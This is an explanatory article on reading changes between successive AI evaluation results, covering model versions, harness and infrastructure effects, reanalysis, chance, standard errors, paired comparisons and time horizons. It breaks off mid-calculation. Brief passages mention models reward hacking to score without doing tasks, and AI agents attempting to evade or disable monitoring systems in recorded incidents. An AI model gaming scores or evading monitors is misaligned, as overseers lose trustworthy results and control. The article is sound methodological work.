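# Reporting changes between successive AI evaluation results

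## What can differ between two evaluation results?

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives an AI model a set of tasks under stated conditions and scores its work by a stated rule. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants. The tasks may be multiple-choice chemistry questions or software jobs that take a skilled person most of a day. The result is a number, most often the percentage of tasks the model got right, and officials, executives and safety boards act on it.

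Two evaluation results can differ for four reasons: a different model, a different test or test set-up, a different analysis of the same data, and chance. For example, a developer may release a new model that is tested on the same questions, someone may correct errors in the questions, or a statistician may reanalyse last year's records with a better method. What to do about a difference depends on its cause.

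### How an evaluator arrives at a score

The evaluator first decides what to measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) recommends defining this precisely in advance, because the definition limits what anyone may later claim from the result. The evaluator then chooses the tasks and writes a protocol for wording the prompts, querying the model and scoring its responses.

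The harness is the software, tools, prompts and limits through which a model attempts the tasks. Many authors use "scaffold" to mean much the same thing. A multiple-choice test can have a very simple harness. GPQA-Diamond, a widely used set of 198 science questions with four options each, needs little more than a prompt template and a few settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Even so, *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs such tests independently, lists four public software packages for this test, with several prompt wordings and default temperatures of 0, 0.5 or 1. When the model has to act over many steps, the harness also includes a virtual machine to work in, tools such as a command line, and limits on time or on the amount of text the model may produce.

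Scoring also varies by test. For GPQA-Diamond, a short program extracts the chosen letter from the model's answer and compares it with the answer key. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, the evaluator runs the model's code against a suite of checks. Other tests use a second language model to grade the answers, and Epoch AI warns that the choice of grader can noticeably change the score.

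A large evaluation also takes a good deal of human judgement. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the process at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems on software tasks. Staff first try the new model on a small practice set, choose a harness and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six independent times on each task in a separate, larger set, for about 1,000 runs in all. Software and human reviewers search the records for "reward hacks", runs in which the model got its score without doing the task properly, and the reviewers re-score these where necessary. The process takes at least one to two weeks. Another team could make several of these choices differently and publish a different figure for the same model.

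### Who uses the result

Developers use evaluations to decide whether to release a model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all test their models in-house before and after launch, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Safety findings can stop a launch. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over safety concerns its researchers had raised.

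The same companies use evaluations to design and check safeguards, the measures that keep a model from giving dangerous help or acting without permission. These evaluations may test the safeguard itself. Testers try to talk a model out of its refusals, and OpenAI has tested its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents in which AI agents attempted to evade or disable them, as Business Standard also reports.

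Buyers read the results too. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the American standards institute NIST counts business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. In March 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which provides central purchasing for the federal government, develop evaluation methods (NIST, *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*, 2026). The agreement covers USAi, a platform where, according to GSA, government employees can explore models before their agencies decide what to buy.

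Regulators' evaluations can have legal consequences. Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate general-purpose models, either to check compliance when other information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. Under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted in July 2026, the Commission may also order urgent interim measures against a provider, such as keeping a model off the market. This requires a preliminary finding that the provider has infringed the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests.

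Misreading a difference between two results can cause harm. A safety board may hold back a harmless update because it mistook noise for a gain in capability. It may also dismiss a real gain as noise and leave last year's safeguards on a model that now needs stronger ones.

### Four causes, and four responses

A version change is a difference in results that comes from testing a different or updated model. Suppose a developer trains its assistant further, and an evaluator tests the new version on the same 200 questions about breaking into computer networks, with the same harness. The score rises from 40% to 58%. (This case and the three that follow are invented.) The new result doesn't change what is known about the old version, for which 40% is still correct. But the developer should review the safeguards and release terms for the new version, since it chose them for a weaker system.

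To be sure whether the model version changed between two results, an evaluator has to know which model produced each one. A product name is weak evidence, because a provider can update the model behind it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore requires evaluators who repeat a test to use a pinned version, meaning a copy the provider keeps fixed, or to record that the provider offers none.

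The harness can also change while the model stays the same. Suppose an evaluator allows thirty minutes for each task in a set of programming problems, and the model solves 30%. A colleague repeats the test with two hours per task, and the model solves 45%. The model has not improved, but it could have reached the higher score all along for any user with two hours to spare per task, so a safeguard designed around the 30% figure may be too weak. Evaluators should raise their estimate of what the model can do, and rerun earlier models with the longer limit before inferring a trend.

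Such differences are common, and some are large. On SWE-bench Verified, switching the harness alone changes GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%, according to Epoch AI. Computer memory can also affect results. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, under six configurations of computing resources after noticing that a momentary spike in memory use can shut down an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. Sometimes the cause is hard to identify afterwards. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA-Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI obtained an average of 55%, plus or minus 3, over 16 runs. Epoch AI believes that evaluation settings explain the gap but says the exact sources are hard to determine because people who run benchmarks often don't report the prompt and temperature they used.

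A score can also change without any new testing. Say a model attempts 300 questions, gets 150 right and runs out of time on 30. One analyst counts the unfinished questions as wrong and reports 50%. Another leaves them out and reports 150 out of 270, or 56%. The model's answers are the same in both cases, so the rise is no reason to tighten a safeguard or congratulate the developer. The organisation should decide which rule suits its purpose, apply it to every model on record, and disclose that it has done so. It should also reopen any earlier decision that relied on the figure it now rejects.

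Real disputes about analysis concern subtler choices. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR generally measures a task's length by averaging the times of the people who completed it. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum author's reanalysis, also accounted for the people who tried and failed. This raised the horizons by 28–47% with no new model runs. The doubling time, which is how long the horizon takes to double across successive models, changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. So this choice matters a lot for estimating how long a task a given model can handle, but little for estimating how fast the field is progressing. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the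 horizons of 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve, and METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements in March 2026.

A revision, such as METR's correction, is a new figure for a model already measured, obtained by correcting the test, scoring rule or analysis. It replaces the earlier figure, whereas a version change leaves two valid figures for two models. The programming test with the longer time limit also left two valid figures, but for one model under two sets of conditions. A report of either figure is incomplete without the time limit.

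The remaining possible difference is chance. Suppose an evaluator gives a model the same 100 questions on Monday and on Tuesday, changes nothing, and counts 71 correct answers and then 67. There is no particular cause to look for, because language models choose their words partly at random. The International Network notes that answers vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider's computers batch requests. It is sensible to average the two runs, and to test more if a decision depends on a gap of 4 questions.

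Two evaluation results can differ by chance alone. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing evaluation results, warns that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Epoch AI tested the model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with various prompts and temperatures and got average scores from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, Epoch AI could not distinguish that spread from chance, and repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much.

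These causes often occur together. A new model is often tested with a new harness, and chance affects every new run. Reanalysis is the exception because both analysts work from the same answers, so chance cannot explain the change from 50% to 56%, although both figures still reflect any chance variation in the original run.

### Standard error and 95% interval

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urges researchers to treat evaluations as experiments and to publish standard errors with their scores. The score from any one test is an estimate. Behind it lies the value that unlimited testing would give, which nobody ever sees. The standard error is the typical distance between the two. Suppose unlimited testing would put a model at 60%. One actual test might give 58% and another 63%; with a standard error of 2 points, results typically land about 2 points away from 60%. (A point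 is a percentage point: from 62% to 65% is a rise of 3 points.)

A 95% interval is a range that usually extends about two standard errors to each side of the estimate. For a result of 58% with a standard error of 2 points, the interval runs from roughly 54% to 62%. If evaluators repeated the whole test many times and built an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value, but any particular interval may miss it.

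NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. The second has a wider interval because the benchmark includes only some of the possible questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the fixed questions while the evidence that they differ in the wider skill, which is what a safety board usually cares about, remains weak. Neither interval accounts for a faulty answer key or a harness that severely limits the model's performance, so an interval can be narrow and still be far from the true accuracy.

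### An example with 500 questions

Suppose a developer has updated a model and wants to know whether the update made it better at a hazardous skill. An evaluator gives the old and new versions the same 500 questions about that skill. The old version answers 310 correctly (62%), and the new version answers 325 correctly (65%).

Because both versions answered the same questions, the evaluator can compare them question by question, which is called a paired comparison. The new version got 55 questions right that the old one got wrong, and got 40 wrong that the old one got right.

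| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 270 | 40 | 310 |
| Old version wrong | 55 | 135 | 190 |
| Total | 325 | 175 | 500 |

Before anyone saw these results, the developer's safety board declared that a rise of 5 points would be material, meaning large enough to change its decision about safeguards. Setting the threshold first follows the advice of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, that evaluators should be clear about what decision their work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. A board that sets its threshold after seeing the results can choose one that supports the decision it already prefers.

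The unit also matters. The rise from 310 to 325 correct answers is 3 percentage points, below the board's threshold of 5. In relative terms it is nearly 5%, which a careless writer could present as almost reaching the threshold. The 3 points are also an estimate, so the true rise may be smaller or larger. If the questions, harness and scoring rule stayed the same, the rise is due to the new version being better at the skill, to chance, or to both.

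## How large a change can chance produce?

Chance alone could have produced the 3-point rise in the 500-question example. If the two versions were equally good at the skill, but 19% of the answers still changed between right and wrong, a gap of 3 points or more in either direction would appear in about one comparison in eight. Chance produces wider gaps on a 100-question test and much narrower ones on a 5,000-question test. Evaluators therefore have to calculate how large a gap chance could produce on each test, rather than use one fixed threshold.

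Other sciences settled long ago how to calculate the size of change that chance can produce. Miller applied these methods to language model evaluations in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which gives formulas for analysing a single score, comparing two models and planning a test. Later researchers have measured how large the terms in those formulas are in practice.

### The luck of the questions

Miller treats a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. With another 500 questions from the same pool, the old version in the example might have got 301 or 322 right instead of 310. This could happen even if it always gave the same answer to the same question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise. Repeating a test doesn't reveal it, because the questions are the same each time.

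When answers are simply right or wrong, the standard error follows from the score. Each question contributes a 1 or a 0. If a share p of the answers are right, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 500), or 2.2 points, for the old version and 2.1 points for the new one. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

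### The luck of the answers

A model can also answer the same question differently on different attempts, which Wang calls prediction noise. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this noise on the 500 programming problems of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 set-ups ten times, for 60,000 attempts. A set-up's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even though nothing changed between runs. The standard deviation, the typical distance of a run's score from its set-up's average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

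The records show how such differences arise. The model Qwen3-32B twice attempted the same change to Django, a software package for building websites. Both attempts began with the same 93 tokens (words or fragments of words), then diverged over a trivial choice of phrase. In one attempt, the model then searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the problem. Bjarnason and colleagues expect such small differences to grow more in longer tasks, but they haven't tested this.

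Both attempts ran at temperature zero. Lowering the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread for any of the six combinations of model and harness, but it changed some scores. With one harness, DeepSWE-preview's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller had already advised against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because it alters the behaviour the evaluator set out to measure.

Averaging several runs works better, but it reduces only the variation between runs. With one of the harnesses, Qwen3-32B scored 23.9% on average, with a standard deviation between runs of 1.4 points. The formula above gives a standard error of 1.9 points for a single run, which includes chance variation in both the choice of questions and the model's answers. Variances add, so the choice of questions must account for about 1.3 points (1.9² is roughly 1.4² + 1.3²). Averaging ten runs reduces the 1.4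 to 0.4 but doesn't change the 1.3, so the total falls only to about 1.4. Doubling the number of questions would have had nearly the same effect.

An average can also omit information that matters to a safety board. With the same harness and its usual temperature, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems on a typical attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once, and only 15.5% all five times. Someone who can retry freely and recognise a success can get much more from the system than the 34.4% suggests.

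### Graders and computers

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists the scoring function among the sources of randomness, along with the model's own sampling and the outside services it calls. A program that compares a letter with an answer key returns the same verdict every time, but a language model used as a grader may not. If such a grader got a random 3% of its verdicts wrong each time, and it graded the same 500 answers twice, about 29 verdicts would differ. Its mistakes would also shrink a true rise of 3 points to about 2.8 on average, because it would mark some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. Grading a sample of the answers twice is an easy way to check how consistent the grader is.

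Computing conditions can affect the difference between two versions' scores more than random variation in either score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compares six resource settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The strictest setting stopped any attempt that exceeded the benchmark's recommended memory and processor allowance, and the loosest had no limit. The same Claude model, with the same harness and tasks, scored 6 points higher under the loosest setting than under the strictest.

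Fewer crashes explain only part of the gain. Between the strict setting and three times the recommended resources, the share of tasks that failed through infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score changed by no more than chance could explain. Most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times the recommended resources, errors fell by another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. The model could now use approaches that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages and running checks that need a lot of memory. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts each.

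Differences in hardware are only partly a matter of chance. If one evaluator always uses a bigger machine than another, averaging more runs won't remove the gap, but a reader who doesn't know which machines they used can't distinguish it from noise. Anthropic has also seen pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its service, though it has not measured this formally. Spreading runs over several days would average that out. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points on agentic coding tests (in which a model works through many steps with tools) until the set-ups are documented and matched. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it rests mostly on one company's experience with one benchmark. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's procedure to choose the resource limits for version 4.0, and report fewer timeouts and errors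 than in version 3.0.

### The standard error of a difference

Now suppose the old and new versions had each answered a different random set of 500 questions. The luck in one score would have nothing to do with the luck in the other, so the variances of the two scores add:

standard error of the difference = √( 2.2² + 2.1² ) = 3.0 points

The 95% interval for the rise would run from about −3 to +9 points. An outsider can calculate such an interval from any two published scores and their standard errors.

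But in the example both versions answered the same questions. A question that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the other, so an unlucky draw of hard questions lowers both scores and hardly affects the gap between them. Adding the variances ignores this and overstates the noise. The correct variance subtracts twice the covariance, which measures how far the two versions' results rise and fall together:

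variance of (new − old) = variance of new + variance of old − 2 × covariance

There is an easier way to get the same answer. Give each question +1 if the new version gained it, −1 if it lost it, and 0 if nothing changed. The example has 55 questions at +1, 40 at −1 and 405 at 0. Their average is 15/500, or 0.03, which is the 3-point rise. The average of their squares is 95/500, or 0.19. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, 0.19 − 0.03² = 0.189, and so:

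paired standard error = √( 0.189 / 500 ) = 1.9 points

The 95% interval is now −0.8 to +6.8 points. It includes zero, so the update may have changed nothing. It also includes 5 points, the rise that the safety board had declared material, so the board cannot yet treat the update as harmless. (The probability that the version has really improved is a different quantity, and needs further assumptions.)

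The two scores alone don't determine this interval. Suppose the new version had gained 20 questions and lost only 5. The scores would still be 62% and 65%, but the standard error would be 1.0 point and the interval +1.1 to +4.9. The board could then conclude that the model had improved, but probably by slightly less than a material amount. If an evaluator publishes only the two percentages, readers can't tell these cases apart.

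Readers who have nothing better can use the ordinary standard error of one model's score to estimate the paired standard error. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models question by question on many tests, and the two standard errors were usually close. In the running example, the estimate is 2.2 points and the true value is 1.9. The estimate works less well on multiple-choice tests when the models do little better than guessing.

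Wang also separated the noise in these paired comparisons into its parts, and found that the luck of the answers usually outweighs the luck of the questions. Pairing has already removed much of the latter. Averaging repeated runs therefore helps a paired comparison far more than it helped Qwen3-32B's single score. The effect is clear on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for two typical models that score around 50%:

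| Method | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed to rule out zero at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Separate samples, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The gain can be even larger when the models are closely related. In one comparison of two training runs that began from the same model, the variation due to the choice of questions was about a sixth as large as the variation due to randomness in the answers.

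The error bar still needs to account for the choice of questions. If it is based only on the spread between repeated runs, it describes performance on those particular questions rather than the wider skill they are meant to test. Wang criticises the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench for using such error bars. They would be adequate for a driving test whose questions are published, because learners need to know exactly those questions.

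### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that each question is drawn independently, which is not true of many tests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several of the questions about it wrong. The test therefore contains less information than 9,622 independent questions would.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* accounts for related questions with the clustered standard error, which social scientists developed for grouped data. The evaluator multiplies each question's difference from the average score by that of every other question in the same group. The evaluator then divides the sum of these products by n², where n is the number of questions, and adds the result to the ordinary variance of the average score. The products roughly cancel when the questions in a group are unrelated, but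 most are positive when the model tends to get those questions right or wrong together, which makes the standard error larger. If every question in a group has the same result, the group counts as one question.

Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three tests. On DROP, a reading test, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one, 1.34 points instead of 0.44. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

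To compare two versions, the evaluator does the same with the +1s, −1s and 0s. Suppose the 500 questions in the running example came from 100 scenarios with five questions each, and the changes within a scenario had a correlation of 0.3. The variance would be 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large. The standard error would rise from 1.9 to 2.9 points, and the interval would widen to between −2.7 and +8.7.

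Repeated answers to the same question form a group too. If an evaluator collects ten answers to each of 500 questions and treats them as 5,000 independent results, the interval will be too narrow. The simplest solution is to average the ten scores for each question and calculate the interval from the 500 averages.

### The smallest change a test can detect

A board should find out what a test can detect before paying for it. The minimum detectable change depends on two probabilities that the board has to choose. The usual choices are a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance, called the power of the test, of detecting a real change of that size.

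At the 5% significance level, an evaluator declares a change when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true change were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all results would fall below that threshold by chance. For 80% of results to exceed it, the true change must be 0.84 standard errors larger, so the minimum detectable change is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. This is about 5.5 points for the paired comparison of 500 questions and 8.5 points with separate samples.

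The calculation also runs in reverse. If a share c of the questions changes in either direction, and the board wants to detect a true change of size d, the number of questions it needs is:

n = 2.8² × (c − d²) / d²

The table gives the results when 19% of questions change, with separate samples for comparison. All figures are rounded.

| True change | Questions needed, paired | Questions needed for each version, separate samples |
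|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3,700 | 9,100 |
| 3 points | 1,650 | 4,000 |
| 5 points | 590 | 1,450 |
| 10 points | 140 | 360 |

The test in the running example was slightly too small to reliably detect the 5-point rises the board cared about. With 500 questions, the evaluator would detect a true 5-point rise only about 73% of the time. The rest of the time, a board that read "no significant change" as "no change" would keep its old safeguards.

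In Miller's worked example, detecting a 3-point change takes 969 questions, and Miller therefore advises that new tests have at least 1,000. The example needs fewer than the 1,650 here because it assumes that the answers contain no randomness. When answers vary, asking each question several times can partly make up for having too few questions. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions (the size of GPQA-Diamond), going from one answer per question to ten reduces the minimum detectable change from about 13 points to 7.5.

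Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many complete runs of SWE-bench Verified each system needs to detect a given difference in scores. At their median level of noise, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs per system, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. These figures account only for random variation in the answers to a fixed set of 500 problems. Supporting a claim about programming ability in general would also require more problems.

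*PolyRoute* tests how well systems sort customer-support messages in 12 languages. Its designers, Khan and Kumar K S (2026), warn that its 322 messages are too few to separate leading systems that differ by less than about 4 points. Four systems are statistically tied with the best one.

Choosing better questions may help as much as adding more. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied 30 benchmarks at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), where researchers compare small models to decide how to train large ones. They defined a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score, and its noise as the variation in one model's score across the last saved copies from its training, relative to that model's average. Using models of several sizes trained on 25 different collections of text, they checked how often the ranking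 of two small models matched that of two larger models trained on the same collections. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted this well, but the ratio of signal to noise accounted for about 63% of the variation among benchmarks.

Ai2's *Signal and Noise*, a blog post on the same work, reports that 16 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had a better ratio than the full test. A safety board could not simply switch to those 16, because the researchers picked them for ranking models in development, and the subjects they dropped may include the hazardous ones. The noise they measured also comes from training, so it is a poor guide to how much a score depends on which questions were drawn. Still, a question that every model gets right lengthens a test without helping to compare models.

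### Tests with few questions

The intervals above rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results follows a bell-shaped normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many specialised tests have too few questions for the theorem to be reliable. They simulated thousands of tests for which they knew the model's true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

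The formula fails most obviously at the extremes. Suppose a model fails all 50 tasks in a test of a dangerous skill. The formula gives a standard error of zero, and so an interval from 0% to 0%, as if 50 failures proved that the model can never succeed. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead, which includes every true accuracy that could plausibly have led to the observed score. In this example, it runs from 0% to about 7%. They also recommend a Bayesian method, which starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely and updates on the results. It gives nearly the same upper limit, and either method takes only a line or two of code.

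Wang considers the normal curve adequate above about 100 questions. The disagreement matters little for scores near the middle of the scale, where an interval that misses the true value 7.5% of the time instead of 5% will seldom change a decision. For scores near 0% or 100%, there is no good reason to use the older formula.

The precision of a paired comparison depends on how many questions changed. Suppose that on a test of 60 questions, the new version gained 9 and lost 3, so the comparison rests on only 12 changes. If the new version were really no better, each change would be like the toss of a fair coin, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time. Using the normal curve would give 8%. With so few changes, an evaluator should use the exact coin-tossing calculation, known as the sign test.

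### Why the best run falls back

The ten runs of Qwen3-32B described above averaged 23.9%, and the best reached 26.4%. If a developer had published only the best run, anyone who repeated the test should have expected about 23.9%. The apparent drop of 2.5 points would have come entirely from the choice of run.

Every score depends on both ability and luck. The highest of several scores tends to be a lucky one, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next run. If luck follows a normal distribution, the best of two runs is on average 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten 1.5, and the best of twenty 1.9. With the median standard deviation that Bjarnason and colleagues found, the best of ten would overstate a model's mean score by about 2.3 points.

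The same thing happens when a developer tests several candidate versions and keeps the highest scorer, except that the candidates may really differ. The fraction of the winner's lead over the group average that is expected to remain on a retest equals the variance in true ability divided by the total variance. If ability and luck both have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that fraction is half, so a candidate that scored 4 points above the average would be expected to score about 2 points above it next time. Keeping the winner is reasonable, since it may still be the best candidate. But the developer should test it again and report the new score, preferably using new questions, because repeating the old ones keeps any luck in which questions were chosen.

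A fall in score can be falsely reassuring when the test measures a hazardous skill. Suppose a safety team runs a test ten times, takes the highest score as a warning, and then adds a safeguard that does nothing. The next run will probably score lower anyway, and the team may credit the safeguard.

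## Which statistics summarise a change?

A developer could report the 3-point rise in the 500-question example as 8% fewer errors and be just as accurate. Such summaries differ most near the ends of the scale. For example, a one-point rise from 98% to 99% halves the errors.

### The size of a rise

In the table, p is the old score and q is the new score, both written as fractions. The figures for time horizons and index points depend on an extra assumption, explained below.

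| Measure | Formula | 62% to 65% | 98% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in points | 100 × (q − p) | 3 | 1 |
| Relative fall in errors | (q − p) / (1 − p) | 8% | 50% |
| Odds ratio | [q / (1 − q)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)] | 1.14 | 2.02 |
| Ratio of time horizons | new horizon ÷ old horizon | 1.14 | 2.02 |
| Elo rating points | 400 × log₁₀(odds ratio) | 22 | 122 |
| Index points | ln(odds ratio) ÷ steepness of the benchmark | 0.6 | 3.5 |
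| Rank change | old rank − new rank | depends on rivals | depends on rivals |

The difference in percentage points gives the number of extra successes. In 1,000 attempts, a model that improves from 98% to 99% succeeds 10 more times. It doesn't show the starting point, which matters when a job has many steps. If a job has 50 independent steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 36% of jobs, and a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 61%.

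The relative fall in errors reflects that kind of gain, but it doesn't show how few errors there were. On a 500-question test, the rise from 98% to 99% halves the errors, but only from 10 to 5. Even if the new version fixed five errors and made no new ones, the sign test gives a 6% probability of a result that one-sided by chance.

Odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, so they rise from 49 to 99 when accuracy rises from 98% to 99%. The odds ratio is useful because it describes the same change whether one counts successes or errors. But readers often take an odds ratio of 2 to mean "twice as likely". A rise from 50% to 67% also doubles the odds but makes success only a third more likely.

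Elo ratings, which come from chess, put odds on a logarithmic scale. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has ten-to-one odds of winning. If each question counts as a game against the same opponent, raising accuracy from 98% to 99% adds 122 points. On chatbot leaderboards the opponents are other models, so a rating gap shows which model people prefer and how often, but not whether either can do a particular job.

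An index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, in this case 41. Epoch AI estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models that took more than one of them, and models that do well on harder benchmarks get a higher index value. An S-shaped logistic curve links the index to the expected score on each benchmark. On a steep curve, a small gain in the index brings a large gain in score. The table is based on the assumption that one index point adds 0.2 to the natural logarithm of the odds. If the curve were half as steep, the same rise from 98% to 99% would correspond to 7 index points instead of 3.5.

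The zero of such an index is arbitrary, so a percentage change such as "up 3%" is meaningless. Small gaps are also uncertain. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's o1 at 142.7 (90% interval 140.9 to 143.7) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3), so the intervals overlap.

Rank hides the most about how much a model's score changed. A model that improves from 98% to 99% moves from fourth place to first if three rivals score 98.2%, 98.5% and 98.8%, but its rank stays the same if the nearest rival is at 97%. A model can also drop in rank without getting worse, because a competitor released a better one.

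### Equal multiples of a time horizon

METR calculates time horizons from a curve that relates a model's success to the length of the task:

ln(odds of success) = α − β × log₂(task length)

Here α is higher for more capable models, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the two terms cancel. If the odds of success halve whenever task length doubles, the ratio of two horizons equals the odds ratio, as in the table. A model that solves 98% of ten-minute tasks then has a horizon of about 8 hours, and one that solves 99% has a horizon of 16.5 hours. An evaluator could therefore report a doubled horizon without testing either model on tasks longer than ten minutes. If the odds fell by only a third with each doubling, the same rise from 98% to 99% would more than triple the horizon.

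The formula also assumes that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 on METR's records of 228 software tasks. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve that has the same shape for every AI system. In a second version, they also estimated each task's difficulty from the systems' successes and failures, as examiners do with exam questions. They allowed a task's difficulty to depend on how long the task takes humans, which family of similar tasks it belongs to, and the task itself.

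Task difficulty hardly rises between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes, and rises in a nearly straight line outside that range. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A system with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely to succeed than one with a 4-minute horizon, whatever the length of the task.

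To check the new curves, the statisticians divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both versions were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures when the systems were pooled, but for most individual systems the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Accuracy improved most for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some of their new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems the curves nearly coincide, so the study changes the interpretation of past progress more than that of the latest models.

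Fithian and Nguyen also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). Equal multiples on METR's chart may therefore represent roughly equal steps in ability, but the minutes on its axis are doubtful, at least between 2 and 30. The study doesn't dispute the exponential trend, but it doesn't establish that the pattern continues for tasks longer than the present maximum of about 30 hours.

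*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which calculated horizons for a collection of mathematical programming problems, similarly warns that a horizon depends on the kind of task and on the people who supplied the times. It therefore describes a model's results on one benchmark, not a fixed property of the model. A ratio of horizons is easier to interpret alongside success rates at a few fixed task lengths, such as 15 minutes, 1 hour and 4 hours.

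### The probability of an improvement

None of these measures gives the probability that the new version is really better. In the running example, an evaluator who starts by treating every size of change as equally likely can describe the true rise with a normal curve centred on 3 points, whose standard deviation is the paired standard error of 1.9. This gives about a 94% chance that the new version is better, and about a 15% chance that the rise exceeds 5 points, the board's threshold for a material change.

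The 94% is 100% minus half of 12%, where 12% is the probability of a gap at least this wide in either direction if the versions are equally good. It therefore adds no new evidence. But "94% likely to be better" sounds much more impressive than "not statistically significant", and a reader may well think it means a large improvement.

*Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) criticises reporting only the probability of a positive difference, because this doesn't show how large the difference is. The remedy is a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. *Time for a change* (2016) sets this range at 1 point either way when comparing two classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. With the same limits, the new version in the running example has an 85% chance of being more than a point better, a 13% chance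 of being practically equivalent and a 2% chance of being more than a point worse. Analysts have to choose the limits, and a board's threshold for a material change is the natural choice.

### How the prior changes the answer

Suppose the board knows from experience that updates of this kind seldom change the score much. It can express this as a prior, a probability distribution for the true change before the test. A sceptical prior might have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 points. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the result, giving more weight to whichever is more precise:

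weight on the result = prior variance / (prior variance + squared standard error) = 4 / (4 + 3.8) = 0.51

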